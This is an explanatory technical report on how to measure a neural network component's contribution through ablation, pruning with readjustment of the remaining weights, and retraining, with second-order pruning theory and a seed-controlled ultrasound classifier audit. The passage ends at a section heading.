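# Measuring what a neural network component contributes: ablation, retraining and approximation

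## What removing a component from a network can mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that chains together a very large number of simple numerical operations. Engineers choose how the operations connect, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside them, called weights or parameters, to fit data. Nobody assigns a job to any particular part of the network, so finding out what a part contributes requires an experiment. The obvious one is to compare the network with a version that lacks the part.

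Removing a component can mean disabling it in the trained network and leaving everything else unchanged, deleting it and training the remaining weights a little longer, or training a new network that never had it. These methods can give very different results. In *Beyond receptive fields*, Tian (2026) found that, on a task that labels positions along human DNA sequences, disabling certain blocks of a network reduced accuracy about 16 times as much as training a network without them.

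### Networks as graphs of components

It is convenient to describe a network as a directed graph in which each node is an operation and an edge runs from one node to another when the second uses the first's result. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write this graph as G = (V, E), where the nodes V are neurons and the edges E are weighted connections. The nodes don't have to be neurons. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, point out that one network often has several valid graphs, some much more detailed than others. A component is therefore any part of a network that can be removed as a unit, at whatever level of detail the investigation needs.

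The smallest component of a network is a single weight. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. In the convolutional networks common in image recognition, a filter is a small grid of weights that computes the same weighted sum at every position of the image. A normalization layer rescales activations to a standard average and spread. Neurons or filters form layers, and layers are grouped into blocks that repeat through the network.

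Transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, need some vocabulary of their own. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the network carries along a list of numbers, and these lists together form the residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens: it computes how much weight each position in the text should have for each other position, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of their contents to the stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

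h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where hₖ is the stream after layer k and Attnₖ is the summed output of that layer's heads. (The equations leave out the normalization layers.) Every component adds to the stream and none overwrites it, so the final state equals the initial token vectors plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. It is tempting to conclude that removing a head just subtracts one term from a sum. It does subtract that term, but every later component takes the altered stream as its input, so the later terms can change too.

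Measuring a component's contribution also requires a number to compare with and without the component. The most common is the loss, the average error of the network's predictions over a set of examples, where lower is better. For a single behaviour, researchers often prefer the logit difference. Given the words "Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a language model produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logit difference is the logit of the right name, John, minus the logit of the wrong one, Mary. This sentence is an example of a much-studied test called the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

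A forward pass runs an input through the network to produce an output. A backward pass works from the output back towards the input to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight or activation. Training alternates the two passes and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this process on a network that has already been trained.

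### Three counterfactuals

Suppose training has produced a network with loss L. Pick a component c, and write w for all the weights outside it. Let L′ stand for the loss of the network without c, which depends on the values of the remaining weights. The three comparisons are then

- ablation: L′(w) − L
- removal with fine-tuning: L′(wₜ) − L, where wₜ is what w becomes after t further steps of training without c
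- retraining: L′(v) − L, where v is the set of weights that training without c reaches from a fresh start

The functions are the same in every line, and only the weights of the surviving parts differ. Any disagreement between the methods is therefore due to how much each one allows the rest of the network to adjust.

Ablation disables c and re-evaluates the network with every other weight unchanged. The difference L′(w) − L, called the ablation loss gap, measures how much this particular trained network currently relies on c. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits, then disabled one neuron at a time by setting its incoming weights to zero. The intact network classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. Disabling neuron 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage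 points, compared with 1.4 for neuron 6. Disabling neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, so the result depends on which behaviour one measures. Disabling two neurons together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses.

Zeroing a neuron in that network had the same effect as removing it, because the neurons had no biases (constants added to the weighted sum). Usually the two differ. The rest of a frozen network still takes an input from c, so the researcher has to supply a value, such as zero, an average or a value from another example. Shah and colleagues caution that "ablation is not removal", because the component stays in the graph and the intervention pushes the activations away from their normal values.

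Removal with fine-tuning deletes the component and continues to train the remaining weights. It measures how much of the lost performance the network can recover. Meyes and colleagues tried this on the image classifier VGG-19, which regained most of its lost accuracy within a single episode of further training, even with up to 80% of the filters in one layer disabled. The resulting loss gap depends on t, the amount of further training, and at t = 0 it is the ablation loss gap. To keep a component out during training, the procedure in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) sets chosen weights to zero, blocks their gradients, and resets the weights to zero after every step. The reset is needed because Adam, a widely used training algorithm, accumulates momentum from earlier steps and can move a weight whose current gradient is zero.

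Retraining means building the architecture without the component and training it from scratch. This tests whether an architecture of this kind needs the component to do the task well. The new weights have no particular relation to the original ones, so the new network may solve the task in an entirely different way, and its performance is little evidence of how the original worked. Performance also varies with the random starting weights, so a single retrained network is weak evidence for a small difference.

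Different ways of removing a component can give very different measures of its contribution. Suppose a model predicts a number x as a·x₁ + b·x₂, where both inputs equal x, and training ends at a = b = ½. Ablating the weight a halves the prediction to x/2. Training b further then raises it to 1 and eliminates the error. A model trained from the start on x₂ alone also makes no error. The original model therefore relies heavily on a weight that the task does not require.

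### One word for two practices

The word "ablation" came to computing from the study of brains. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) describes it as the selective removal or destruction of tissue to understand what the tissue does, a technique more than two hundred years old. In these lesion studies, researchers infer that a region takes part in producing a behaviour if damage to the region impairs that behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes ablation in a neural network as the counterpart of a lesion.

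Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, credit Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, with bringing the term "ablation" to technical systems. He used it in a 1970s tutorial on speech-understanding programs, which combined several modules of knowledge. Although engineers had designed every module, they could not tell how much each one added to the result, so Newell proposed removing modules and observing the change in performance. The method requires a system that keeps working, even if less well, when a part is missing, because a crash shows only that the program needed the part to run.

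In deep learning, the word has since taken on two meanings. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, kept the sense closest to a lesion and intervene on a frozen network. Papers that introduce a new architecture usually contain an "ablation table", which lists variants of the design that each lack some feature, and these variants are mostly trained separately. Hütten and colleagues observe that such tables mainly serve to justify design choices, and that the label is now used even for tuning training settings. The paper that introduced DETR, an object-detection transformer, is typical in reporting that average precision fell by 3.9 percentage points when all the encoder blocks were removed before training. Hütten and colleagues instead took a trained DETR and set random portions of its attention weights to zero, from 5% to 50%. Both count as ablation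 studies in their own fields. Lillian and colleagues thought deep learning had misapplied the term, since varying an architecture is more like a parameter search than a biological ablation.

*Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), a thesis on gamma-ray astronomy, defends the retrained sense. It defines the ablation of an input feature as retraining the model without it and recording the fall in performance. It contrasts this with methods that analyse an existing model to learn which features it relies on. The thesis argues for retraining on the grounds that the new model never has to handle inputs unlike those it trained on, a problem that arises when part of a frozen network is disabled.

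Notation does little to clarify which procedure a study used. *AblateCell* (2026), which presents an automated system for running ablation studies on biological models, writes the effect of a component as f(C) − f(C∖{cᵢ}), the performance of the full set of components minus that of the set without cᵢ. The formula alone doesn't specify whether the network is frozen or retrained. The term "retraining" is also ambiguous. The zero-and-hold procedure described above is a case of removal with fine-tuning, but its own paper puts it under the heading "Retraining". To compare the two practices, Tian reserved "ablation" for the frozen intervention and "retraining" for the fresh training run. This report follows that convention from here on, whatever name a given study used for its own experiments.

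### What depends on the answer, and what it costs

The relevant counterfactual depends on the purpose of the measurement. Interpretability researchers look for circuits, which Barez and colleagues define as subgraphs of the network whose components jointly contribute to a behaviour. These researchers are studying the trained network itself, so ablation is the natural test. However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that later components may adjust when an earlier one is removed, which partly preserves the behaviour and makes the removed component look less important than it was. Model editing also concerns the network as already trained. Shah and colleagues choose sets of components to ablate so that an image classifier stops making a certain error or can no longer recognize one class, without additional training.

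Pruning aims to produce a smaller network that takes less compute to run. An engineer who plans to fine-tune the network after deleting components cares about the loss after fine-tuning, however much it rises immediately after the deletion. A designer deciding whether the next model should include a certain kind of layer will train that model from scratch, and so needs to know the loss of a network retrained without that kind of layer.

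Exact measurement quickly requires a lot of computation. Shah and colleagues count 2,306 filters in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and 22,720 in the larger ResNet-50. In a vision transformer, they treat each row of the weight matrices as a component, which gives 82,944 components. Ablating those rows one at a time on 10,000 images would take some 829 million forward passes. Testing combinations would take far more, but it matters because the effects of removing individual components do not simply add up. Even ResNet-18 has about 2.7 million pairs of filters and 2 to the power 2,306 possible subsets. Retraining takes more computation still. Each retrained network can be used for all the images, but every component or combination tested needs its own full training run, so testing just the single rows of the vision transformer would take 82,944 runs. *AblateCell* therefore uses a fixed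 number of runs, much smaller than the number of components, and tries to use them on the components likely to matter most.

The other option is to estimate the effects without measuring each one. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient methods that multiply the gradient at each component by the change an intervention would make there, which scores all components with two forward passes and one backward pass. Regression methods ablate many random subsets of components and fit one score per component, so that the scores add up to a prediction for untested subsets. Shah and colleagues used between 50,000 and 200,000 random subsets for each network. Second-order methods use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights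 change. They can therefore estimate the damage from deleting a weight even where training has driven the gradient close to zero, and how much of that damage adjusting the remaining weights could undo.

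## The theory of removal with and without readjustment of the other weights

Setting a weight to zero moves a network from one point in the space of possible weights to another. If the move is short, the shape of the loss near the starting point predicts the damage, and nobody has to run the network without the weight. Write w for the full list of trained weights, now including those to remove, and δ for a list of changes to them. The Taylor expansion of the loss around w is

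L(w + δ) − L(w) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

Here g is the gradient, and gᵀδ is the sum of each weight's change times the slope of the loss along that weight. H is the Hessian. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves along each weight, and its off-diagonal entries measure how pairs of weights interact.

At a minimum of the training loss, g is zero, because otherwise a small step against it would lower the loss. The gradients on individual training examples can still be large, as long as they average to zero. The first term therefore vanishes, and for changes small enough to ignore the higher-order terms, the curvature term alone determines how much a removal raises the loss.

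### An example with two correlated inputs

Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is r. A model predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂. Its mean squared error is

L(a, b) = (1 − a)² + (1 − b)² + 2r(1 − a)(1 − b)

Training finds a = b = 1, where the loss is zero. Setting a to zero removes x₁. If b stays at 1, the loss rises to 1, the variance of the missing input. If b is refitted, the loss reaches its minimum of 1 − r² at b = 1 + r. The best guess of x₁ from x₂ is r·x₂, so refitting recovers only that part of x₁. At r = 0.9, the loss is 1 without refitting and 0.19 with it. A first-order estimate of the increase in loss is 0 in both cases, because the gradient at a = b = 1 is zero.

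### Optimal Brain Damage

Pruning by curvature goes back to 1989, when Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, set out to shrink a network that read handwritten digits. They defined the saliency of a weight as the increase in loss caused by deleting it. Measuring this by deleting each weight in turn would have been prohibitively laborious, so they estimated it from the expansion, with three simplifications. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, that the loss was nearly quadratic, and that H was diagonal, so that the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs. If weight k goes to zero and the others stay put, δ contains −wₖ in position k and zeros everywhere else, which leaves

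cost without readjustment = ½ Hₖₖ wₖ²

The diagonal assumption doesn't affect the result for a single deletion, because all the other entries of δ are zero. In the example, the curvature along a is 2 and a = 1, so the formula gives exactly 1, which is the increase in loss from ablation. The formula also shows why it is risky to delete weights just because they are small. Deleting a small weight in a sharply curved direction can raise the loss more than deleting a large one in a flat direction.

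Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights from a network with 2,578 of them, in order of saliency, and compared the predicted loss with the actual one. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that the actual loss rose faster than predicted. They attributed this to the neglected interactions, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which matter more as the deleted weights get larger. When they trained the remaining weights further, they could delete about 1,500 weights with almost no change in performance.

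They also used the saliencies to study architecture. In an earlier network with 10,000 weights, they found that large groups of weights were expendable, and removing the entire second-to-last layer halved the network's size. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, but the network misclassified fewer test digits than before.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

A few years later, Hassibi and Stork rejected the diagonal assumption in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*. Every Hessian they examined had many off-diagonal entries comparable to the diagonal ones, which means that other weights can often compensate for a deletion. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, therefore allows all the other weights to change when it removes weight k. It finds the weight change δ that minimizes ½ δᵀHδ subject to δₖ = −wₖ, which sets weight k to zero.

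A Lagrange multiplier λ handles the constraint. Write eₖ for the list with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere. Setting the derivative of

½ δᵀHδ + λ(δₖ + wₖ)

with respect to δ to zero gives Hδ = −λeₖ, and therefore δ = −λH⁻¹eₖ. The constraint then requires λ = wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ, where [H⁻¹]ₖₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. Substituting this back yields

readjustment: δ = −(wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ) H⁻¹eₖ

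cost with readjustment = ½ wₖ² / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ

In the example, H has rows (2, 2r) and (2r, 2), and the first diagonal entry of its inverse is 1 / (2(1 − r²)). The loss therefore rises by 1 − r², and the readjustment adds r to b. Both results match the direct calculation exactly, because the loss is quadratic and its gradient is zero at the starting point.

The two formulas for the increase in loss differ only in whether they use Hₖₖ or 1/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ. The term 1/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ equals Hₖₖ minus the curvature that adjusting the other weights can cancel, so it is never larger. The two terms are equal if weight k does not interact with any other weight, as when r = 0. Optimal Brain Damage therefore estimates the ablation loss gap, while Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the loss gap after removal with fine-tuning, assuming fine-tuning runs until the remaining weights converge.

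Hassibi and Stork tested the difference on a nine-weight network trained to compute "exclusive or", whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the smallest weight, deleting the weight with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score and applying Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight. The network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon made no errors and needed no further training, while the other two could not be retrained to zero error. On the MONK's problems, three benchmark tasks based on logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. A follow-up paper, *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (Hassibi, Stork and Wolff, 1993), found that the further training Optimal Brain Damage requires may make a network generalize worse.

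### Removing a group of weights

The same derivation covers a group of weights, such as all those in one filter. Let u be the list of weights to remove. Let P be the block of H that belongs to them, M the corresponding block of H⁻¹, and N the columns of H⁻¹ that belong to them. Then

cost without readjustment = ½ uᵀPu

cost with readjustment = ½ uᵀM⁻¹u

readjustment: δ = −NM⁻¹u

*The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) uses these formulas to remove whole rows and columns of weight matrices from language models.

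The off-diagonal entries of H are one reason why the increases in loss from removing weights one at a time do not sum to the increase from removing them together. In the example with r = 0.9, deleting either input raises the loss by 0.19 with readjustment, but deleting both raises it by 2 + 2r = 3.8 because no weight is left to readjust. Without readjustment, the increases from the two single deletions sum to only 2, which omits the interaction term 2r. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) points out that the sum can be too low or too high, since two weights with small scores may have a large joint effect and two with large scores may be partly redundant.

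Interactions between units affect the results of removal in real language models. In *CoCurve*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated the interactions between attention heads and groups of MLP neurons. They then removed sets of units that each had little effect on performance when removed alone but interacted strongly. Performance was worse than after matched removals in 19 of 20 groups of capabilities, by up to 23.7 percentage points. Their method ablates each unit once and infers every interaction from the similarity of the resulting changes in output. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this took 768 ablations, compared with the 294,528 needed to test every pair.

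### Where the theory fails for deep networks

The expansion is only reliable near the trained weights, and pruning half of a network moves the weights far from there. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues therefore remove weights in many small rounds and re-estimate the curvature after each one. They used 40 rounds to remove half of a model's rows and columns.

Removing weights can do damage even where the local curvature is low. In *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026) estimated low curvature for the output projection, the matrix through which attention heads write to the residual stream. Yet the model was notably damaged when they set half of the weights in this matrix and half of those in an MLP matrix to zero. They suspect that this happened because of a few residual stream channels with unusually large values. Tiny changes to the output projection barely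 affect the loss, but large ones would disturb these channels, on which the MLPs rely.

A deep network is also rarely at a minimum of its loss. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues list three reasons: training may have stopped early, the loss used for pruning may differ from the one used for training, and each round of pruning moves the weights further from the optimum. They tried a short round of fine-tuning between prunings to bring the gradient back towards zero. In their smallest model, with 125 million parameters and half of its rows and columns removed, this lowered perplexity from 49.8 to 36.5. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.) Fine-tuning also improved the intact model, from 27.7 to 23.4, so some of the gain was unrelated to pruning. Larger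 models did not benefit from the fine-tuning.

Gong and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the intact and the pruned network. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the predictions are the same. The intact network is therefore an exact minimum, however badly it was trained. The drawback is that any change in the predictions counts as damage, even one that makes them more accurate.

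The theory is least informative about retraining. In the two-input example, the loss without x₁ has a single minimum, so a model trained from scratch on x₂ alone also reaches b = 1 + r, and the increase in loss is again 1 − r². A deep network's loss has many minima, and the expansion describes the loss only near one of them, so comparing pruned networks with networks trained from scratch requires experiments.

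### Making the Hessian small enough to use

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which meant 6.5 million entries for the digit network of Le Cun and colleagues and would mean about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a language model with 7 billion weights. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) adds that the matrix may not have an inverse. In the example this happens at r = 1, when the inputs are copies of each other and any a and b that sum to 2 fit equally well. Hassibi and Stork avoided this problem by adding a small constant to the diagonal.

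Keeping only the diagonal is the cheapest approximation, and computing it takes about as much work as computing the gradient. It gives up the interactions, however, and with them any estimate of readjustment. Most methods that keep some of the interactions start from the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. In its usual "empirical" form it replaces the Hessian with

F = average over examples of g(x)g(x)ᵀ

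where g(x) is the gradient on a single example x. Gradients that cancel in the average g do not cancel here, because the products of each gradient with itself cannot be negative along any direction. The approximation assumes a network close to a minimum, and it can still go wrong there. The model in the example fits every data point perfectly, so all its gradients are zero and so is F, although the true curvature along each weight is 2. Language models never predict text perfectly, which makes this less of a problem for them.

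Even the part of F that belongs to a single layer is too big to store. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 17 million weights, so its block of F has 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues approximate such a block by a Kronecker product G ⊗ A, a large matrix made by multiplying a copy of A by each entry of G. A holds the average pairwise products of the layer's inputs, and G holds those of the gradients at its outputs. Each has about 17 million entries, and inverting them gives the inverse of the large matrix. The approximation requires assuming that inputs and gradients are statistically independent and that layers do not interact.

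Yusupov and colleagues dropped the second assumption and used a sum of Kronecker products that spans several layers. On a network of 8,000 weights, small enough to compute the true Hessian, their approximation matched it with an R² of 42.3%. This was rough but still useful. They damaged all the MLP layers of several language models and then fine-tuned one type of attention matrix at a time. The value projections, which determine what content a head moves, had the strongest estimated interactions with the MLPs, and fine-tuning them recovered the most performance.

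### Layer-by-layer reconstruction

Another way to shrink the problem is to replace the loss of the whole network with a separate objective for each layer. A layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W. Layer-by-layer reconstruction looks for a matrix Ŵ with the required number of zeros that changes the layer's output as little as possible on some sample text, as measured by

‖WX − ŴX‖²

This is exactly quadratic in the weights and has its minimum at Ŵ = W, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula is exact for it, even for large removals. The Hessian is proportional to XXᵀ. *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon* (2017) noted that it depends only on the layer's inputs, so it remains exact after several rounds of pruning. The two-input example is a problem of this kind in which W has one row and two columns.

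Exact readjustment takes too much computation for large language models. Each row of a weight matrix loses different weights and so needs its own inverse Hessian, which makes the computation grow with the fourth power of the model's width. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) goes through the columns in a fixed order and lets only the weights in later columns compensate for each deletion. All the rows can then share one sequence of inverses, and the computation grows with the third power. The method took about four hours on a single GPU to prune OPT-175B, which has 175 billion parameters. With half of the weights removed, perplexity was 8.21, compared with 8.35 for the intact model. Deleting the smallest half of the weights instead raised perplexity above 40,000.

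*ROSE* (2026) lowered perplexity at most levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero) by changing the fixed order. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues point out a deeper weakness, which is that the objective ignores how much each layer's output matters to the final loss. Reducing the error in individual weight matrices can therefore make the whole model worse. In *S³*, Ghriss (2026) gave every row its own inverse and obtained a smaller error than SparseGPT in 178 of the 196 weight matrices of Qwen3-0.6B, but the model's perplexity was 154, compared with 126 for SparseGPT. The same change helped the larger Qwen3-1.7B, lowering its perplexity from 56 to 46.

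### Second-order pruning of language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments strongly suggest that readjusting the remaining weights helps. Ghriss pruned Qwen3-1.7B to the "2:4" pattern, which sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero so that certain GPUs can skip them. Perplexity rose from 21 to 126 without readjustment, and to 46 with it.

Comparing SparseGPT with Wanda, a popular and faster method, is also close to comparing removal with and without readjustment, though the two methods pick somewhat different weights. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of the corresponding input, and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The square of that score is proportional to the increase in the layer-by-layer objective that Optimal Brain Damage predicts from removing the weight.

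Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, tested both methods on models with up to 405 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. They also introduced Whisper, a variant of SparseGPT that computes the Hessian of some MLP matrices mainly from differences between pairs of inputs, in order to preserve the distinctions that a layer makes. Their perplexities for two Llama 3.1 models were:

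| Method | Readjusts other weights | 8B, 50% sparse | 8B, 65% sparse | 405B, 50% sparse | 405B, 65% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | – | 5.84 | 5.84 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Smallest weights | no | 150.9 | 34,000 | 40.27 | 11,000 |
| Wanda | no | 8.76 | 36.48 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
| SparseGPT | yes | 7.80 | 14.51 | 2.59 | 4.86 |
| Whisper | yes | 7.64 | 13.07 | 2.57 | 4.68 |

At 50% sparsity, readjustment makes a modest difference, but at 65% it more than halves the smaller model's perplexity. These figures may overstate how well all the calibrated methods perform, because the text used for pruning came from the same dataset as the test text.

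Perplexity can also hide a large loss of ability. In *SpenseGPT* (2026), setting half of the MLP weights of Qwen3-32B to zero lowered its average score on four benchmarks of mathematics, science, instruction following and programming from 71.7 to 60.3 with SparseGPT, and to 19.0 with Wanda. According to *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026), pruning to the 2:4 pattern without fine-tuning is unusable in practice. It more than doubled perplexity and reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to a few percent. Fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens after pruning restored all of the lost accuracy.

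Removing whole heads and groups of neurons is harder still. When Gong and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way, without readjustment, perplexity doubled from 6.4 to 12.9. At 40% it was 59.1, which was still the lowest perplexity among the eight methods they compared.

One-shot methods fail at high sparsity, even with readjustment. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) found that Llama 2 7B pruned with SparseGPT had a perplexity of 7.0 at 50% sparsity, 27.8 at 70% and 1,369 at 90%. At 95%, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found a perplexity of 5,619 after 15 minutes of SparseGPT on one GPU. A method that also uses second-order information, but removes the weights gradually while training on 524 million tokens, reached 13.5 in about ten hours on four GPUs. When the same method removed 90% of the weights in one step, the loss rose catastrophically,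 as expected of an approximation that holds only for short steps.

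## Experiments that train a network without the component

No formula reliably predicts the result of a new training run, so finding out how well an architecture works without a component requires training it without that component and comparing it with the full network. This is hard to do well because chance differences between training runs are often as large as the effect being measured.

### Designing a fair comparison

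The networks with and without the component should learn from the same examples in the same order and be tested on the same data. A training program uses a random number generator to set the starting weights, the order of the examples and any random distortions of them, and a number called the seed determines the generator's output. Researchers therefore train each network once with each of several seeds and compare the runs that share a seed. Even in these runs, the weights that the two networks have in common may start from different values, because the network without the component has fewer starting weights to draw.

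The training settings should suit both networks. If researchers tune the learning rate only for the full network, the reduced one is at a disadvantage. Training both networks with equal computation can mean using the same number of training steps or the same number of arithmetic operations. A smaller network does less arithmetic per step, so it gets more steps when the number of operations is equal.

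Removing a component also shrinks the network. If performance falls, the cause may be the loss of that component's particular function, or just the smaller number of weights. Researchers can separate these by filling the gap with an ordinary layer of about the same size. Comparing the full network with the filled-in version tests the component's design. Leaving the gap empty tests whether the network benefits from having anything there, which matters more to an engineer who wants a smaller model. (Pruning researchers face a similar choice when they train a pruned architecture from scratch.)

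The number of seeds limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. Suppose the differences between matched runs have a standard deviation of s. With n seeds, a 90% confidence interval extends t·s/√n to either side of the average difference, where t is a multiplier that is larger for small n. This distance is 1.7s with three seeds, 0.95s with five, 0.58s with ten and 0.27s with forty. A single seed gives no estimate of s, so nobody can tell whether the difference is more than chance.

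Failing to find a difference in performance between the full and reduced networks does not show that there is none. To show that a component is dispensable, researchers choose the largest fall in performance they would tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin. The reduced network passes if the whole confidence interval for the fall is below that margin. Researchers should set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one that the network happens to meet.

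### What retraining costs

Leaving out each of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters in turn would take 22,720 training runs per seed, or 227,200 with ten seeds. Leaving out each possible pair of filters in turn would take about 258 million runs per seed.

Retraining a language model without each component in turn takes a lot of compute, even for a short list of components. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models for *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using 576 GPU-hours for each. These models have 128 attention heads, so training one model without each head would take about 74,000 GPU-hours for a single seed. Ablating the same heads takes one training run and 128 evaluations.

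Barez and colleagues describe a design called a forked run, in which several continuations start from one partly trained network and differ in a single factor. This takes less compute than separate full runs because the continuations share the training before the fork. A late fork can also reduce noise, because runs that separate late tend to reach solutions joined by a straight path of low loss, while runs that separate early may end in quite different minima. However, the component has already shaped the weights by then, so a late fork is closer to removal with fine-tuning than to retraining. The timing can also change the result, because poor data early in training can cause permanent deficits that the same data would not cause later.

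Researchers who do retrain from the start usually test a few large groups of components rather than every small one.

### An audit of an ultrasound classifier

*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a complicated network that sorts ultrasound images into ten classes needed its extra modules. A small pretrained network extracts features from the image, using an attention module to change the weight of different regions. A router then sends the features to two of four subnetworks, called experts. A gate mixes the experts' output with that of a shared fallback branch, and gives the experts less weight when the network is uncertain. An auxiliary probe supplies one of the uncertainty estimates.

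The reduced designs kept the same pretrained network. "Experts only" kept the router and the experts but dropped the attention module, probe, fallback and gate. "Simple" replaced all the extra modules with one ordinary block, sized so that the whole network had 2.411 million parameters, compared with 2.438 million for the full design. "Slim" used a narrower block and had half as many parameters.

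Song and colleagues also varied the training objective. They trained some networks with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and others with an evidential objective, under which a network learns to output an amount of evidence for each class. They used the same ten seeds for every variant, with six variants on a main dataset of 4,403 images and three on a second dataset of 16,520, for a total of 90 networks.

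The main score was macro-F1, which combines false alarms and missed cases into one number per class and averages those numbers over the classes. The reference was the full network with the evidential objective, and the margin was a fall of 0.01 in macro-F1. The table below gives averages over ten seeds on the main dataset, with standard deviations after the ± sign. The last column is the loss after calibration, which rescales each network's confidence using a separate set of images.

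| Variant | Objective | Parameters (millions) | Macro-F1 | Calibrated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | evidential | 2.438 | 0.790 ± 0.017 | 0.427 |
| Experts only | evidential | 2.121 | 0.785 ± 0.013 | 0.432 |
| Simple | evidential | 2.411 | 0.778 ± 0.024 | 0.443 |
| Full | cross-entropy | 2.438 | 0.789 ± 0.011 | 0.373 |
| Simple | cross-entropy | 2.411 | 0.783 ± 0.015 | 0.376 |
| Slim | cross-entropy | 1.229 | 0.789 ± 0.022 | 0.368 |

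All five comparisons of macro-F1 with the reference were inconclusive. The experts-only network scored 0.0055 lower on average, with an interval from −0.0145 to +0.0036, which is compatible with both no effect and a fall larger than the margin. With an interval this wide, the experts-only network could have passed only if its average had been within about 0.001 of the full network's. The interval implies an s of about 0.016, and with that much noise, an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 0.0055 would require roughly 60 seeds.

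The second dataset was even noisier. The simple network with cross-entropy scored 0.0107 higher than the full one but did not pass, because the lower end of its interval was −0.0129. The full network's scores varied about three times as much between seeds as those of the simple networks. Matching the seeds did not reduce s, which was about 0.041, the same as for unrelated runs. On the main dataset, matching had reduced s from about 0.021 to 0.016 for the experts-only comparison.

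Calibrated loss differed much more clearly, but mostly because of the training objective. With cross-entropy, the simple network had a lower calibrated loss than the reference by 0.050 (interval 0.030 to 0.071), and the full network by 0.054. Removing the modules changed the loss by only 0.003 when both networks used cross-entropy. Among the networks with the evidential objective, experts-only passed the test for calibrated loss, which allowed an increase of 0.02, and the result for the simple network was inconclusive.

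A component can also matter for one purpose and not for another. Song and colleagues tested how well each network's confidence distinguished familiar images from fetal scans, which were absent from the training data. The simple network with cross-entropy did worse than the reference, and its interval crossed a limit they had set in advance. They therefore ruled it out as a general replacement but recommended it for classifying familiar kinds of images. In the equivalent test on the second dataset, which used lung scans, the interval did not cross the limit.

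In three trained networks, the team also forced the gate to use only the fallback branch or only the experts. The results differed on 1.0% of images, so the gate had little influence on the finished networks. This is consistent with the small differences after retraining. However, the retrained networks lacked several modules at once, so the retraining experiment could not show whether a useful module had offset a harmful one.

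The confidence intervals cover only variation between training seeds. The main test set had 880 images, so a difference of 0.01 in accuracy is about nine images, and a different set of patients might have given a different ranking. The public data also lacked patient identifiers, so images of one patient may have been in both the training and test data.

### Training a language model without a reward for copying

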